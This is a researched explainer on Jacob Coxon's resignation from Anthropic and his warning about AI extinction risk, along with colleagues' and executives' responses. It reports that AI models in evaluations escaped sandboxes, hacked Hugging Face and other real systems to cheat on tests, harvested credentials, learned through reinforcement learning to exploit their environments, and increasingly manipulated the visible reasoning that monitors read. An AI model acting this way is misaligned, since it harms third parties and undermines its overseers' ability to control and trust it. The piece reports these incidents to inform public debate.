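# Jacob Coxon's warning of human extinction from AI, and Sam Altman's remarks in San Francisco, September 2026

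## Who is Jacob Coxon, and what had happened in AI before he resigned?

Jacob Coxon is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and publicly warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the "frontier labs", the companies that train the most capable AI models. He wanted the labs to coordinate and slow their race. Two researchers still at Anthropic said publicly that he was right about the danger, and the heads of rival companies endorsed a slower pace. On 15 September, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in San Francisco that the world was "right to be afraid".

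In the summer of 2026, before Coxon's warning, models from both of his employers broke into other organisations' computers during tests. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no lab could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

### Coxon's work

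Coxon was 27 when he left Anthropic. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on projects including the model GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he had been at the company for four months, too short a time for his shares to vest.

Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* describes his three years at the two companies as pretraining work. Some reports wrongly call him a safety researcher. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model gains most of its raw ability by learning from very large amounts of data. Developers use later stages to shape how the model behaves, and safety researchers study whether that shaping has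 worked.

A pretraining researcher is well placed to see how much more capable each new model is than the last, usually before the public does. He also hears how his colleagues talk about the danger, which was the subject of a good part of Coxon's warning. The job gives no special view of what executives decide or what the safety teams find. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He also acknowledged, as Gizmodo noted, that he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe. His testimony is therefore some evidence about the speed of progress and the mood inside the labs, but much weaker evidence about whether either company had compromised safety in a particular case.

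### The terms of the warning

Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. People fear the speed of this process. Beatrice Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that each generation could build the next one faster than humans could on their own.

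In September 2026, AI was speeding up AI research at OpenAI but not yet running it. Fortune (2026) reported figures that OpenAI had just released about its own research. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) now handled much of that work. But people still set the research priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours.

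Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment concerns whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given. Value alignment concerns whether it holds to sound principles when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when a situation is unlike anything in its training. Pachocki concedes that the boundary is blurry, but the distinction is useful for understanding what happened in July, when OpenAI's models pursued a goal with great determination and ignored nearly everything that the people who set it would have taken for granted.

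### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into part of the production systems that run its service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the entire campaign to AI agents, which had left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know which model had powered the agents.

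On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own. The newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the public had never seen had been taking an internal test of hacking ability. The test ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep models away from outside systems. OpenAI had left off the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure the most the models could do. The models got out onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to take them. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution, while Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, wrote that the models had done it to cheat.

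The damage to Hugging Face's users was small. The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. OpenAI published the full tally in a technical report on 26 August, and it was worse than the first accounts had suggested. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had run their own code on 41 production servers, taken complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also got into accounts belonging to users of other services. Inside OpenAI's own network, agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool the company uses to detect intruders.

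The technical report also showed that OpenAI had missed warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to the agents but decided that the test did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI also found that its own training may have encouraged this behaviour, which is arguably the most troubling detail of the affair because the developers did not want it. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, rewards a model for results, and the model adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. During one such run, Axios reported, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and in some cases they earned reward for doing so.

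OpenAI shut down the research model, restricted access to it, and paused some of its other work. It also delayed its next major model, Astra, but released it before Coxon resigned.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs, and on 30 July it published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In three cases, a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, had gained access to the real systems of an outside organisation. According to its prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet connection, but Anthropic and an outside testing company had left a connection open by mistake. Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude had not needed to force its way out.

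In the most serious of the three cases, Claude extracted credentials and got into a database that held several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the credentials it collected there to get further into the company's systems. In the third case, Claude broke into a company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed anything.

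Anthropic at first judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, but it revised that view in a fuller assessment in September. It added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and wrote that Claude's reasoning had leaned towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic's researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from points within the original episode, each time making it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had cited the case in which Claude stopped of its own accord as grounds for cautious optimism, but when the researchers re-ran that model, it continued the attack more often than not. Newer models did better in a simulated replication, taking severely harmful actions in roughly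 30% of attempts, against roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but Anthropic was unsure how well such simulations predict real-world behaviour.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, also said that summer that its models had hacked real systems during testing, so the problem was not just one company's carelessness. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic found a model pursuing its own purpose. In every case they described, the models were trying to finish the exercise they had been given, but used methods that no sensible person would have approved. These cases are good evidence that developers cannot yet rely on their models to respect limits, but they are not by themselves evidence that such models would set out to harm humanity.

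### The employees' letter

On 28 July, between the two companies' disclosures, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of progress accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to back joint work with other countries on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

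Pacing AI development means deliberately leaving more time between advances in what models can do, while pausing means temporarily stopping it. The signatories wanted the tools to exist in case the world came to need them, but were not asking for either measure at the time. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause".

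A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders; Pachocki and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, from OpenAI; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Most employees did not sign it. An early count that thezvi quoted found 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff listed on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (about 2%). The proportion among senior staff was evidently much higher.

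The letter does not mention extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of that outcome, complained that the signatories were understating the danger, and that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean security breaches when many signers had something far worse in mind. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but approved of it, because it let people sign without first agreeing on how bad things might get. Both believed that many of the lab employees who signed had privately held fears that the letter did not state. Six weeks later, Coxon publicly warned of extinction.

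### OpenAI's leaders in the week before

Altman had been talking about slowing down since July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he said, the day after the letter appeared, that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. In late August he told TIME that OpenAI "clearly had some missteps as a company", a remark ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) also reported.

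On Thursday 3 September, before Coxon had said anything in public, Altman gave two interviews. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set the pace from then on. He told Bloomberg Television that the industry had done "a terrible job" of explaining what people stood to gain from AI, and that OpenAI had done a bad job itself, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Fumbled at Communicating AI Benefits*. Altman thus treated unease about AI both as a sensible response to the technology and as partly a result of poor communication.

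Pachocki's essay, published on Sunday 6 September, is much more specific. Based on internal results, he strongly expected that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. One of his two main reasons for worry was that existing methods of alignment training are fragile. Developers can reward a model for good conduct, but that conduct may not carry over to situations the training did not cover. Pachocki cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example. Developers can also steer a model towards good conduct through the data it learns from, but enough later training on very hard objectives can teach it to adjust its good-sounding thoughts to suit the goal. He thought a rival's model had probably done this in one of the summer's other incidents.

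His second reason concerns monitoring. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reported that the company could rely on this less and less. Models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improvements in pretraining, Coxon's field, were making them much smarter even when they wrote out no reasoning.

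Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. But in the same essay he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier. He also wrote that the need for defences against dangerous AI was the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Pachocki was helping to run the race that Coxon would soon denounce from outside.

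The companies' actions in these weeks were similarly mixed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had temporarily halted some training and some security tests. Anthropic's own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes pacing within a company as putting safety ahead of speed when the two are in tension. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

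Both companies were also preparing to go public. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of more than $1 trillion, though its planned listing had slipped towards 2027. Companies preparing to list have equally strong reasons to keep releasing better models and to look careful while doing so.

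### Timeline, July to 15 September 2026

Reports differ by a day on when Coxon announced his resignation. Nolan gives Monday, but *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer both give Tuesday (8 September).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
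| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible |
| 28 July | Employees of frontier labs publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents of unauthorised access by Claude |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a model more powerful than Astra |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its changes since the incidents, including a temporary pause in some training |
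| 3 September | Altman gives interviews to Axios and Bloomberg Television |
| 6 September | Pachocki publishes "An Alien Mind" |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic and posts his warning |
| 15 September | Altman says in San Francisco that the world is "right to be afraid" |

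## What did Coxon say, and what did he ask for?

Coxon first gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive, as Gizmodo noted, and then announced his resignation on X late on 8 September in a thread of seven posts, totalling fewer than 350 words. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced the thread in full that evening, and Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, did the same the next morning. Over the following days Coxon spoke to Axios, TIME, WIRED, CNN, CBS, Megyn Kelly and the BBC. In those interviews he gave reasons he had left out of the thread and said a few things that were not entirely consistent with it.

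### The thread, post by post

Coxon first criticized his employers. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote, and both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. His criticism included Anthropic, although he told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview that To Vima republished, that he had moved there earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety.

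In the second post, he predicted that the companies would soon build "superhuman systems that can hack anything", transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources". His only support was that everyone had watched AI progress in each of these areas, and that progress was not slowing. This is reasonable for hacking, given the summer's intrusions, and for at least one field, mathematics. It is less convincing for power and resources, where the summer's closest example was models collecting credentials to finish a test.

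The sentence that made Coxon famous is in his third post, where he wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. If anything, he thought the public was hearing too little, because many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. He added that no other human activity is as dangerous. This went further than the statement that Altman and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in 2023, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Coxon ranked AI above both, but did not argue for the ranking. TIME recalled the 2023 statement in its interview with Coxon, reprinted in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*.

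In the fourth post, he addressed why people who believe this carry on. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. Fortune explained the reasoning that if every rival would be less careful, Anthropic has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely.

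Coxon told TIME that OpenAI had many more staff who were there for the money or had not really thought about the stakes. If so, not all of "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone, which slightly weakens the earlier post. He also said that OpenAI's tendency to leak made it difficult to talk candidly and harder to tell what its executives really thought. At Anthropic, by contrast, people debated the risks openly. His testimony is therefore better evidence of what people privately feared at Anthropic, where he spent four months, than at OpenAI, where he spent most of his three years.

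Coxon made his main moral objection in the fifth post, where he wrote that to accept the race and enter the "endgame" was "a hubristic gamble", and that nobody should launch one from "a private company's Slack". He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's staff used a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss how powerful their models were becoming. He found it "kind of insane" that such work was happening on engineers' laptops in San Francisco rather than in a desert bunker, like the Manhattan Project. He said that anyone who tries to "speedrun alignment", meaning to solve it in a rush while racing, should first have "extraordinary confidence" that no better path exists. This is arguably the best argument in the thread, because it does not depend on extinction being likely. Someone who thinks the danger is small but real, and that a slower path is available, has the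 same reason to object.

The last two posts are about remedies. Coxon was "optimistic about the potential for coordination" because he thought warning shots like the Hugging Face intrusion had made pacing agreements between US labs more viable. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race. He then asked researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start a "superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". RL is reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which OpenAI's agents had learned to exploit their surroundings. He also asked whether researchers would keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

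### The argument, from the race to extinction

Coxon never laid out his case as a chain of steps. Put in order, the thread and the interviews contain this one:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to build AI that improves itself. Coxon asserts this from experience. Pachocki's essay bears him out on OpenAI.
2. No company will stop alone. Coxon argues for this step. Each expects a less careful rival to take the lead if it stops, and Anthropic's staff use that expectation to justify going on.
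3. Companies under this pressure will eventually take more risks with safety. He argues for this too, but as a forecast. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", he told Axios, or skip steps in overseeing the models. He gave no instance of Anthropic having done so.
4. AI will soon speed up AI research, and each improvement will speed up the next. Here he extrapolates. In TIME the main example was mathematics, where OpenAI had announced that it had resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with roughly 10,000 agents working at once for 88 hours. If that trend continues and extends to AI research, Coxon fears a feedback loop.
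5. Nobody can yet reliably control such systems. He argues for this from evidence, namely the summer's intrusions and the models' awareness of being tested, which he described to Axios as "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".
6. Systems that improve themselves could become capable enough to refuse human commands. He told the Wall Street Journal that he feared this, but in the thread he simply assumes it.
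7. AI outside human control could kill everyone. In the thread he asserts this, and the only support he offers is that the people building AI believe it.

Coxon offered less evidence for extinction than for the earlier steps in his argument. He told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that things were speeding up and were not under control, which are also the two claims for which he could point to recent events. A reader could accept both and still doubt that everyone would die, because he did not explain in his thread on X how that would happen. He discussed possible routes to extinction on Megyn Kelly's show on 10 September, but most people encountered his argument through the thread.

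### How soon?

Coxon gave several dates, which refer to different events. He said the people building AI believe it could have killed everyone by the end of the decade, but that humans could lose control of it sooner. He told the Wall Street Journal that the world was on track for many of the most aggressive scenarios, in which "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", meaning the end of 2027. He told TIME that models escaping human control was "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people act.

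Coxon attributed some of the most dramatic phrases to his colleagues. He told the Wall Street Journal that many of them now used "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the path to self-improving models. In WIRED, he said colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). In the thread, he put "endgame" in quotation marks and criticised the people who accept it.

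He told the BBC that some colleagues were quietly making backup plans, including thinking about buying rural property in case of instability. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) gives the time frames he mentioned there as two years in the worst case and six months to a year for a scenario Amodei had described, in which swarms of bots hijack parts of the internet. If the detail about property is accurate, it is better evidence of sincere fear than private conversation is, because talking requires no commitment. But the detail is second-hand, and he did not say how many colleagues he meant.

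All of these dates concern future systems. According to TMZ's summary in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), Coxon told CNN that people did not have to worry about AI wiping out the world "yet".

### Three versions of the warning

Within two weeks, people were discussing at least three different claims as "Coxon's warning".

| Version | Whose belief? | How likely? | By when? | On what condition? |
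|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread, 8 September | "The people building AI" | It "could" happen | The end of the decade | None stated |
| BBC interview, 13 September | Coxon's own | "A strong chance" | The near term | If AI development does not slow soon |
| Many press summaries | Coxon's, or nobody's in particular | "Could", later treated as a prediction | This decade, or 2030 | None |

In the thread, Coxon reports what other people believe, and two colleagues at Anthropic promptly confirmed his report. Their agreement shows that the belief is common among people who know the technology well, but not that it is true.

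Coxon gave his own view on the BBC, telling Laura Kuenssberg's Sunday programme that failing to slow AI development soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term. This is stronger than the thread's "could" and than the "decent chance the whole thing goes wrong" he had described to TIME four days earlier. The claim is conditional, so someone who expects a slowdown could accept it and still think extinction unlikely. "Strong" and "decent" can't be compared directly with the percentages that other researchers have given.

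The third version developed gradually in the press, beginning on 9 September. The Philadelphia Inquirer was careful to attribute the belief to the teams building AI. Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, did the same in the body of the article, but the headline attributes the warning to Coxon and doesn't mention the builders. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the third post in full, but its opening sentence described Coxon and two colleagues as themselves "warning it could destroy humans this decade". According to the title of a CBS News video linked from CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Coxon "says he believes" that out-of-control AI development could kill everyone.

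This shift had some basis, since the Wall Street Journal's report on the day he resigned already described Coxon as worried that such systems could "spiral out of control and destroy humanity". He plainly shared the fear he was reporting. But readers no longer saw the claim that many insiders held it too, which made the warning easier to dismiss, because one young man's opinion about the future carries less weight than a report about the private views of the people in charge.

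Other changes were plain errors. The headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, includes "within a decade" in the quotation, though Coxon didn't write that. The phrase moves his deadline from the end of the 2020s to 2036. The article itself quoted the post correctly. CTV News quoted Coxon as accusing the companies of "playing with our lives", then gave his actual word, "gambling", a few lines later.

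By 11 September, news coverage had turned the report of a belief into a countdown. In *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), TMZ promised readers "just how much time we have left", two days after it had told them there was no need to worry yet. On 21 September, IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (2026) described Huang, whose company makes most of the chips used to train AI, as rejecting "predictions" of extinction by 2030. Most of these headlines kept the word "could", but a dated forecast leads people to ask whether it will come true. In the thread, Coxon had mainly asked them to consider why people who believed this were still building the technology.

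### What he did not allege

Coxon accused neither company of a specific act of misconduct. His closest charge was that neither was acting responsibly, though in interviews he was kinder to Anthropic than that suggests. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had found its safety efforts earnest. He told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not believe it was currently cutting corners. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

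Coxon said in the Wall Street Journal that no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms humans across a range of tasks unless governments intervene or the industry slows down together. On this view, even the most careful company acts irresponsibly by taking part in the race. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon did not call the safety work fake, but thought it inadequate given the pressure on it.

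PBS reported Coxon as saying that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety. He did not say this in the thread, and it fits poorly with his description of Anthropic's efforts as earnest. He made a narrower criticism of motives to Axios, saying that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

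According to Gonzales, Coxon remained enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine, and saw those benefits as another reason to get the transition under control.

### What he asked for

The thread contains two proposals and one appeal, all brief. The first proposal is for pacing agreements between US labs. Coxon presented these as increasingly achievable but did not describe their terms. In TIME he said that, at a minimum, leading companies should agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement, which would mean not using their powerful internal models to speed up work on the next ones. He suggested to WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start with such restrictions and that wider international agreements might follow.

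This request is more specific than one for a general slowdown, and harder for the companies to grant. At OpenAI, agents were already handling much of the troubleshooting that researchers used to do for each other. An agreement would have to specify how much of this help counts as acceleration, and outsiders would need a way to check how a company uses its unreleased models. Coxon did not address either problem in the thread.

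His second proposal is a "temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He wrote that the world did not seem on track to prevent a global race and that preventing one "may require costly actions", and he gave the ban as an example. Such a ban would be a pause, which goes further than pacing. He did not say who would impose it, how long it would last or what would end it.

Summaries altered this condition too. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), an article on Megyn Kelly's website, presents the ban as a fallback to consider if companies and governments cannot agree to slow down. In the thread, Coxon linked the ban to the global race, and a ban that covered other countries would itself need an agreement between governments. He told the BBC that a slowdown would work only if it included China, because otherwise the lead would pass to whoever kept going. This is close to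 the reasoning he criticised at Anthropic, where people also fear what a less careful rival would do with the lead. But Anthropic's staff concluded that they had to stay in front, while Coxon concluded that the rivals had to be brought into the agreement.

Coxon asked for less than some politicians did. The week before he resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause model development until a regulator had set new rules. Coxon said only that a temporary ban might be needed. He had signed the summer's employee letter, which did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but by September he evidently wanted the companies to start slowing down.

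Coxon appealed to his former colleagues. He told TIME that he had discussed leaving with many of them, and that they broadly agreed the industry's course carried significant risks, but he also described an "atmosphere of almost resignation". People had accepted that the race was happening, he said, and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Coxon wanted them to stop treating the race as inevitable and to "call for different conditions". He did not tell them to quit, although he had quit himself. When TIME asked whether he regretted his own part in advancing the technology, he answered "Definitely". He hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, and explain to people what the coming years might look like.

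Coxon addressed all of this to companies, governments and researchers. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had failed to say what "we" are supposed to do about it. Coxon did make proposals, but the thread contains no advice for the public, so the complaint is fair if that is who "we" means. In October he turned to local government and proposed rules for frontier AI in New York City, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026).

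## Who backed him, and what exactly did they back?

Within a day of Coxon's thread, two researchers still working at Anthropic had publicly supported it. A former colleague, a new member of OpenAI's board and politicians in the United States and Britain soon expressed alarm too. But they were not all supporting the same thing. Someone who agreed with Coxon might have meant that the people building AI fear it could kill everyone, that the fear is justified, that the companies are acting irresponsibly, or that development should slow down. A person can hold one of these views without the others. For example, a researcher can think the danger is real and still think their employer is handling it as well as anyone could, and a politician can want new rules without having any opinion about extinction.

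### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

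When Hubinger wrote "we" in his post, he was reporting on his colleagues too, and this confirms what Coxon had said about them. The 10% is Hubinger's own estimate. The Next Web pointed out that it was not a company forecast, and that a subjective probability about an unprecedented event is not a measurement. Hubinger's remark that his company had no plan for aligning superintelligence is better evidence than the "we" or the 10%, because it requires no forecast. As head of alignment science, he should know whether there is a plan, and he had little to gain by telling the public that there was none.

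Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models was low. According to a Sky News report carried by Manx Radio, he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that builds smarter versions of itself, and said this was happening "faster than we thought". Coxon had made the same distinction between present and future systems when he told CNN that people did not need to worry "yet".

Hubinger did not endorse the accusation at the start of Coxon's thread, that neither company was acting responsibly. He defended Anthropic as "trying its best", and Coxon also thought its safety work was earnest. Both described a sincere company racing towards something it did not know how to control. Coxon thought it was irresponsible to carry on in that position, however hard the company tried. Hubinger, who stayed at the company, did not draw that conclusion.

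### Marks's five points

Samuel Marks wrote a longer reply in a personal capacity. News outlets disagree about his job. Axios called him Anthropic's scalable-oversight lead, as did City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, while Nolan wrote that he leads its Cognitive Oversight team. His post says only that he does safety research at Anthropic. He called Coxon's thread "very worth reading" and set out his view in five points.

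Marks opened by writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly quite soon. He wrote that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones, which supports Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private than they sound in the press. The signatures on July's pacing letter fit this pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* counted five of Anthropic's seven co-founders among the signatories, whereas only about 10% of the company's staff had signed by an early count. But the letter does not mention extinction, and a co-founder risks less by signing than a junior employee does, so the signatures are weak support.

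Marks then said that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He did not exempt his own employer. In his thread, Coxon gave only the fear of rivals as Anthropic's motive.

He also wrote that developers cannot program an AI to behave as they would like, in the way they can with ordinary software, and that AIs "frequently severely misbehave". His example was that AIs from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. This describes OpenAI's models well, but it is less accurate for the three cases Anthropic disclosed in July, in which Claude had not needed to break out.

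In his fourth point, Marks wrote that existing methods can "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour, but that nothing can robustly align them. "Insofar as there is a plan", it is to make AIs good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. Each model would help to align a more capable one. For this to work, each must be better at alignment than whoever trained it, and must use that skill as intended. An unnoticed flaw in an early model could affect how it trains the next, and people would find it harder to check the work as the models became smarter. Pachocki had already reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, which is one of the main ways to catch such a flaw.

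Hubinger and Marks hardly disagree, although Hubinger said there was no plan and Marks described something like one. Marks was describing a hope that the method will improve in time. According to Nolan, both companies are counting on more powerful models to work out how to build safer ones, so people outside Marks's team share that hope.

Marks wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" to work out how to build AI more safely, and that this was the intent of the July letter, which he had signed. The letter itself asked only for tools that would make slowing down possible, without stating a wish to slow down.

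### Benton and Christiano

Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, listed Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but he had already left. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, published on 11 September, that he had left two weeks earlier and would soon join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. These supporters therefore include two current Anthropic researchers, not three.

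Benton criticised the companies more strongly than Hubinger or Marks did. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thought it was "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. He expected that within a couple of years people might share the world with AI agents smarter than any human, whose drives might diverge from those of their overseers. "Humanity may not survive this transition", he wrote. He blamed the competition more than any one company, which is close to what Coxon said in his interviews.

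Support from OpenAI's side was more limited. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he said he shared the fear of a rapid cycle of AI self-improvement. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". This is a strong statement for a company director, but it is conditional, and Christiano gave no odds that anyone would build such a system before alignment improved. The outcome he described also falls short of the human extinction Coxon warned of.

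Coxon's central claim, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, is therefore much better supported at Anthropic than elsewhere. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have long presented their company as more safety-minded, so it probably attracts people who already worry about extinction. Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, and colleagues who build products may think differently. Amodei is not a safety researcher by title, and he told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but he was not speaking specifically about extinction.

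### The politicians

Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, reported that hundreds of people in and around the industry responded to the resignation, some alarmed and some doubtful. Lawmakers mostly talked about what governments should do. Senator Bernie Sanders promoted his plan to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Representative Lori Trahan, who had recently introduced a bill to regulate advanced models, wrote that it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", Lichtenberg reported, but that remark gives little indication of what he would do about it.

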